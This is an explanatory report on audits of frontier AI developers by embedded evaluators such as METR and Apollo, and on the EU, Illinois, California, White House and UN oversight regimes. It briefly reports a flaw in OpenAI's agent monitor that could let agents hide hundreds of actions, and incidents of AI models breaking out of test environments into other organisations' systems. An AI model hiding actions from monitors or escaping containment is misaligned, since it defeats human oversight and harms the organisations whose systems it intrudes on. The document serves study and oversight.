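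Apollo did win some protection. OpenAI accepted that it could not withhold or redact material just because it was unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo could therefore warn readers that a conclusion rests on hidden evidence, but it could not stop OpenAI from hiding the evidence and would have to rely on the company's restraint.

Under a further rule, Apollo can publish an employee's statement, such as an engineer's claim that a team ignored a warning about a model, only if it finds independent proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose that and explain what it means for its findings. The rule is sensible because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives the company a say over testimony about itself, and the most useful testimony is often about things nobody wrote down, which are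 hard to prove independently.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise because OpenAI often approves each team's members and chooses whom they may interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the article's main point. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the agreements, reached the same conclusion. He noted that the assessors cannot access Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that none of them is assigned to check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

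METR can examine safety practices in general at Anthropic, but only one training run at OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. It described the agreements as the first phase of a longer programme and as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge that AI companies had signed in September. Altman had promised more than the accord required, so OpenAI could honour the accord without keeping his promise.

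### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, each indicating how much confidence an audit justifies. The scale helps to compare such arrangements.

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-1 matched the industry's best practice at the time. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word, and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and auditors at AAL-4 could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues consider both of these levels unachievable for now, and recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

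Under its published terms, METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes close to AAL-2. METR can check Anthropic's statements against the company's internal records, and it can examine incidents and everyday practice as well as individual models. SecureBio's review of a chapter that Anthropic wrote belongs at AAL-1.

OpenAI's agreements are harder to place, but they are probably nearer AAL-1 than AAL-2. Apollo and METR will see training records that outside testers have rarely seen, which points towards AAL-2. But each agreement covers only selected models or a single training run, OpenAI controls the contact with staff, and four deep but narrow studies do not add up to an assessment of the company. Transluce's planned study of release decisions would help to fill that gap.

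An arrangement's level can also fall in practice. If Anthropic's staff moved sensitive discussions to a channel that METR could not read, METR would unknowingly be relying on the company's word again. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems, so they want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds. This favours a permanent team like METR's over a four-month project.

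The scale's 48 authors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which is awkward because they helped write the standard by which others may now judge their work. However, most of their own agreements fall short of the level they set for leading companies.

### Choosing and rewarding the assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which the signatories of the 2024 letter wanted to prevent. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anybody says so. By contrast, California's secretary of state chose the people who examined voting machines, and the vendors had to cooperate or risk losing approval.

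METR and Redwood provided unusually frank evidence of this pressure. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them after the Hugging Face incident, and said that nothing important to their conclusions was missing apart from the redactions. But they also said that, in making some drafting and redaction decisions, they had considered the risk that companies might stop inviting outsiders after serious incidents. An honest assessor might think it reasonable to soften a report slightly in order to be allowed to write the next one.

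Business ties create a more familiar conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in the technology publication *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but it is awkward to criticise a client that might make another offer. Faculty's owner, Accenture, is a commercial partner of Anthropic and helps other businesses adopt Claude. Accenture also built Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, and outside examination contradicted the claim that the model's results were "unbiased".

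METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and is funded by donations. In August 2026 it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months, so it probably doesn't depend financially on any one company's goodwill. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies give METR access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Losing that access would limit what METR could study, even if it had plenty of money.

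Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and the industry. Of these, standard terms would have made the biggest difference in autumn 2026. OpenAI negotiated separately with four organisations and agreed different rules with each, and an assessor that insisted on better terms risked losing the work to a competitor.

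Critics also doubt that such small teams can cover a whole company. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in much larger teams and have decades of established procedure to follow. He predicted that METR's staff would spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents.

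He is right that six people can't certify that a company is safe. But a small team can find serious faults if it can choose what to inspect, as the academics who examined California's voting machines did in a few weeks. Anthropic's arrangement is therefore better suited to exposing problems than to giving reassurance, and a year without reported problems would not prove that the company is safe.

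### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. At the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. On 1 October the company told the news agency AFP that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the allegations included work involving an outside evaluator.

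Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company had told him, only orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR had been his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he had been told he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, reported in Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three said Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before passing them on.

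OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express quotes in full, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and "a significant breach of trust" going beyond what the letter described. They said they forgave good-faith mistakes, had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and encouraged critical debate about safety every day. They also said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and agreed with the letter that models' reasoning needs to stay open to monitoring.

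The public cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information the researchers mishandled or who received it. A company may have good reasons for keeping such details private, including fairness to the people it has dismissed. Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but OpenAI signed a narrow agreement with METR six weeks later.

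The dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators, even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate. The company described a serious offence only in general terms, and it apparently concerned contact with outside evaluators. An engineer who has to brief Apollo next month cannot tell from that description what is forbidden, so the safest course is to say as little as possible. OpenAI's selection of interviewees makes this worse, because managers will know who spoke to the assessors.

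OpenAI could reduce this effect without discussing the three cases. It could publish a list of what employees may tell assessors, promise not to discipline anyone who keeps to it, and allow the private interviews METR proposed. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's team like colleagues is simpler to follow, but nobody has yet reported how it works in practice.

All three researchers criticised OpenAI's November agreements, arguing that the terms would make it easy for the company to hide whatever it wanted. Balesni recalled watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access. Balesni has a personal grievance against the company, but his description fits the terms OpenAI published.

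### What the evaluators have published

By early December the embedded programmes had published little. OpenAI's four agreements were weeks old, and Apollo's four months will run into March 2027. Three earlier or separate pieces of work give a better idea of what to expect.

METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents between 21 July and 11 August 2026. OpenAI gave the researchers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but it escorted them on site and did not let them take their computers off the premises. They found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs. This resembles the Swiss case, in which Scytl was supposed to have corrected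 the flaw in its voting system two years before outsiders found it again.

OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a short summary on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. They accepted these terms for a pilot and said they expected more openness in future. Withholding technical details was reasonable, because a full description of the weaknesses might have helped someone exploit them. There was much less reason to hide the existence of redactions, and Apollo's later agreement is better on this point.

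METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It published its review of the section on *misalignment* (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend) on 20 October and its review of the section on automated research on 5 November.

On 5 November, METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic is improving its models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the rate of improvement had risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

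METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, without AI Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees said AI made them about 12 times as productive, because employees answered quickly and one person's productivity is a poor guide to a whole company's progress.

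Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because inside access let it include models that the company had not released. An outsider who plotted only the released models might have concluded that progress had jumped once and then continued much as before.

Readers cannot check most of this, however. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Its researchers also disagreed about how to interpret some of the data, so the missing evidence might have led other experts to a different estimate.

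Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted the criticism. "We redacted a lot," he wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show competitors how to speed up too, which would increase the dangers that worried METR. The argument is reasonable, but it would justify hiding almost any important finding about AI research. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, and investors might welcome news of rapid progress that alarms safety researchers.

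In spring 2026 METR could assure readers that redactions had removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. By November it had seen far more evidence, but it could show readers much less of what it had seen. Evaluators with deeper access will often face this problem, because sound conclusions depend on the information a company most wants to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which would let someone besides the company's managers and the assessor weigh the hidden evidence.

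McCandlish said that the November study was separate from the embedded programme and had begun well before it. METR's newer agreement should allow fewer redactions, since the reasons for faster research do not involve customer data or legal advice, and only some of them concern model architecture. METR's next report on Anthropic will show how narrowly the company interprets those categories.

The study also raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what the company will do as its models become more capable. The threshold is for "dramatic acceleration" of research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the study and the policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would soon publish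 its own analysis. METR is free to disagree with that analysis in public, but Anthropic decides whether the threshold has been reached because the policy is its own.

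## Who can compel an audit of a frontier AI developer

METR sees Anthropic's internal records because Anthropic invited it to. The EU's AI Act lets officials have experts examine a model without the developer's consent. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor. California has passed rules for auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to use an auditor. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies.

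| | EU AI Act | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | developers offering the most capable general-purpose models in the EU | developers with revenue above $500 million and a very large model | auditors; no developer needs an audit | six companies that signed |
| Who picks the examiner | the European Commission | the developer | the company that wants an audit | the developer |
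| What the examiner may see | the model, including source code | everything "reasonably necessary" | whatever the company agrees to show | not specified |
| What becomes public | nothing has to | a summary and a redacted report | information about the auditors | not specified |
| Penalty for refusing | up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | none for developers | none |

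### Europe can send in its own experts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Developers must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers based outside the EU have the same duties if they offer their models there.

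The Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the Commission selects. The panel can set off an investigation, which may go through four steps:

1. The panel sends the Commission's AI Office a *qualified alert*. This is a reasoned warning that a model may pose a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for the systemic-risk group.
2. The Commission demands documents and information from the developer.
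3. If the documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts to do this, including members of the panel, and demand access to the model and its source code.
4. The Commission can then order the developer to comply with the law, reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

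The Commission can also start at the second step without an alert. A developer that withholds documents or access risks the fine shown in the table, though it can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission both chooses the examiners and can take the product off the market, an arrangement also found in California's review of voting machines. The Act gives academics a clearer role than any of the American arrangements do, because a professor on the panel could help raise an alert and later examine the model, backed by the Commission's legal powers.

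But the panel has little power of its own. The Commission may ignore its alerts, and the panel has to ask the Commission to demand a developer's records because it can't demand them itself. Its members may therefore have to base their suspicions on published tests and reported incidents, so they would have trouble spotting a danger known only inside a company. The Act also doesn't require the Commission to publish an evaluation, so the public might never learn what the experts found.

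The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, and developers of models put on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have announced a fine or an expert evaluation of a model under these rules. It may have demanded documents, which it can do without telling the public.

### Illinois requires an audit but lets the developer choose the auditor

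Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and only five senators voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Illinois enacted it despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. From 2028, large developers must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An outside auditor must check every year whether the developer has followed the rules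 on these plans and on its safety reports.

The developer writes much of the standard for its own audit. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, but the developer decides when a model's abilities become dangerous and what to do about them. A company with lax thresholds could therefore pass every year. The audit is better suited to catching a company that breaks its own promises. None of the four assessors OpenAI hired in November 2026 has been asked to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

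The independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. But it may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may forbid copying or even note-taking. California's voting-machine reviewers also worked in a locked room, but the state set the terms of their work.

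Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general is entitled only to the redacted copy. This is a serious weakness, because only the attorney general can sue under the law, and the removed passages may contain the evidence for a case. Brundage and colleagues suggested giving regulators unredacted reports in some cases for similar reasons.

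The Illinois penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that refused an audit five years in a row would owe at most $13 million if each refusal counted as one violation. Even a company that just met the revenue threshold would have more than $2.5 billion in revenue over that time. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, 300 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation. A large developer is more likely to comply with the Illinois law to protect its reputation than to avoid the penalty.

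Illinois also protects employees who report dangers, but the protection may not cover conversations with the auditor. In the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, the bill's whistleblower section covers staff responsible for handling safety incidents who report to state or federal authorities, their managers or certain colleagues, but it doesn't mention outside auditors. OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute over contact with outside safety organisations, so an employee might reasonably want written protection before speaking to an auditor.

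The federal government could also challenge the audit requirement. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, reported in July that the government had not challenged similar laws in California and New York, but said the Illinois law might be more open to challenge because it requires an annual audit. Illinois could avoid a conflict if a federal law, regulation or guidance document set equivalent requirements for audits and incident reports, because the state law allows it to let developers follow those instead.

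### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI bills on 9 September 2026, but neither requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes the bills as preventing AI companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology, though its headline is misleading.

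AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial or business interest would be likely to impair their judgement. They also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. An auditor can lose its registration over a confirmed violation, which can also be referred to the attorney general.

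SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier. The state can credential an auditor that shows enough expertise in AI risks as an *independent verification organisation*. If somebody sues a company over harm from its AI model, the company's use of such an auditor is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers a modest incentive to seek an audit, but it could also tempt them to choose the least demanding auditor with the credential. The state must publish its criteria for granting and withdrawing the credential by May 2027, and those criteria will have to prevent this.

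The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to accept earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. OpenAI supported both bills and asked Congress for mandatory national rules.

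California may go further. On 18 September Newsom ordered faster work on the register and asked for recommendations by 16 November on several stronger measures, including placing state-approved verifiers inside frontier AI companies. That would make embedded evaluators answerable to a public authority, if the state could also require companies to admit them. California already requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child-safety audits under SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

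### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, so it created no new legal duties.

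Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended access to other computer systems. They also promise to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor assess it, and an independent board committee receive both their reports. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. The law firm warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating the pace of development.

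Administration officials met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

The deadline for hiring the auditors thus falls a month before the deadline for the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful if an auditor helps expose gaps in a draft. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work. California's law forbids this, and the accord, as published, does not address it.

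Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, makes a broader version of this criticism. She points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and outside checks on their work.

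Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit from the rules she proposes. Another critic, Patrick Sullivan, works for the audit firm A-LIGN. The summary of his article *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) says that a credible market would protect careful auditors from cheaper competitors. Strict accreditation could also shut out academics and small nonprofits that know far more about AI models than an accounting firm does.

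The criticism is still correct. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that companies may use an "auditor or evaluator" and that the accord sets no common testing method. In a Financial Express opinion article, a business adviser and start-up investor similarly argues that audit rules in general should state who counts as independent and what happens when a company refuses to cooperate. He also proposes that an independent security expert, rather than the company, decide what to remove from a public report. That would address the problem METR had at Anthropic, which could redact the evidence METR had found most useful.

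The accord gives only faint support to legislation, saying that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would turn some of them into law. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill includes requirements for internal risk management, corporate governance and independent outside evaluation. Until Congress passes it, nobody can use it to demand an audit. If it became law with audit and reporting duties as strict as those in Illinois, developers could follow the federal rules instead of the state's.

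### A UN panel without access

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. The member states appointed its 40 members from a shortlist drawn up by the secretary-general. The panel assesses research for governments but has no power to inspect a company or demand its records.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in the summer of 2026, which led to a dispute over the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticise the report for not explaining how the panel protects itself from governments and industry. The report names its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much they gave or on what conditions. It also omits members' declarations of interests. The researchers stress that none of this shows that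 anyone has captured the panel. Dignum does not seem opposed to having such a panel, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

Publishing the members' interests would be easy, and the European Medicines Agency already does so for its experts. Protecting the panel from government influence is harder. Tucker and colleagues cite the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and say it is unclear whether the AI panel's reports will face a similar process. They recommend pooled funding and a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and the UN office that serves as its secretariat.

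They also object to how the panel handled disagreement and evidence. The panel noted that no member endorsed every point but, much like New York's task force on algorithms, did not set out the competing views. It warned that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, yet relied heavily on developers' figures for its own claims about what AI can do. The panel could have explained how far it trusted those figures. But without its own access to the newest models, it has to use the figures or say much less about those models.

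### The scientists' letter on containment

In late October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries signed a letter calling for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. The signatories included Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Habertürk's *Bilim insanlarından yapay zekâ için uluslararası denetim çağrısı*, citing Reuters, reports that the proposed body would set common safety and containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reports 350 signatories from 31 countries, probably based on an earlier list.

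The letter followed incidents in which AI models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, including Hugging Face's. The signatories wanted developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks at first and to submit them to independent scrutiny. They argued that voluntary commitments were not enough. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, who signed, said the incidents so far had been relatively minor, but an attack on important infrastructure could be serious. He compared the proposal to independent investigations of air accidents.

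Aviation is a helpful model. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for investigations without policing airlines itself, and countries give their own investigators the legal power to secure wreckage and records. An AI body could work the same way, but only if governments passed laws requiring companies to report incidents and open their systems. The United States would have to be one of those governments, since all six companies that signed the accord are based there.

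Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents resulted from engineering errors and don't show that AI threatens humanity's existence. He may be right, but that is a weak reason to reject the letter's proposals. Aviation investigators also deal mostly with engineering and human errors, and keeping a dangerous program off the internet is an ordinary precaution. LeCun's argument does count against citing the break-ins as proof of a wider catastrophe to come.

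Around the same time, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's most senior technology official, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with the risks of AI systems that escape control. The Commission's powers over models on the European market are stronger than anything in the letter. But the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so it might not cover a break-in by an unreleased model during a test in California, even if the victim were European. Developers' duties to manage systemic risks may still cover some of this pre-market work. The Commission could settle the question by explaining how it applies the exemption.

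### When one government controls another's access

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, before their release if possible. It has no legal right to demand a model, so it depends on agreements with companies. In 2026 the US government was preventing American developers from giving the institute early access, even if they were willing. The Trump administration lifted this block in late October, according to Habertürk.

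A government can have a defensible reason for such a restriction. An unreleased model that is good at finding security flaws could be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and even an ally might handle it carelessly. But access is most useful while the developer can still change or delay the model. If Britain had to wait for public release, attackers could start using the model before the institute had finished testing it.

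In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for federal agencies to examine frontier models before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. It reversed the decision after 18 days. Tucker and colleagues criticise this as executive discretion without a statutory process. The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a model, but the government can issue such an order without first getting an independent audit or telling the public what was wrong.

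The EU is in a stronger position than Britain because it can make access a condition of selling in its market. But this power has not been tested against an American ban on such access. If the US government forbade a company to show a model to the Commission's experts, the company could face a European fine if it complied with the ban, or an American penalty if it didn't. It might then withhold the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from some of its uses, but the experts would still be unable to examine it.

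### Governments' own use of AI

Most of these instruments apply to companies that build AI, so governments that use it face much less scrutiny under them. The AI Act covers government use most broadly. It applies to civilian authorities, including welfare agencies that use AI to assess claimants, and lets national regulators demand documents about high-risk systems once those rules take effect. But it excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same model to businesses and an army, it must follow the Act for the commercial version, but the army's use is exempt.

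The Illinois law counts only nongovernmental bodies as developers, so it would not apply to a federal laboratory that trained its own model. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the armed forces used a company's model in a lawful operation and the model contributed to 60 deaths, the company's framework would not have needed to address that danger.

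California's new laws don't make state agencies audit their software either. But an earlier law requires the state to inventory the high-risk automated decision systems its agencies use or plan to use, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Outsiders can use an inventory, like New York City's list of algorithms, to learn which systems to ask about. In the White House Accord, the companies commit to monitor their models, but the government makes no promise about how it will use them. The UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. The scientists' proposal could be broader, since it refers to organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks, which could include military agencies. Governments would have to agree to that, and they have usually kept weapons out of such arrangements.

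Military AI therefore depends mainly on older forms of scrutiny, such as legislative committees, internal inspectors and public auditors with security clearances. In the United States, GAO, the congressional audit office that examined the cost of missile defence, has a legal right to most agency records and can hire outside specialists. It can report to Congress on a classified system without publishing the details. The Pentagon doesn't have to follow its recommendations, but Congress can refuse to pay for a system that GAO has judged inadequate.
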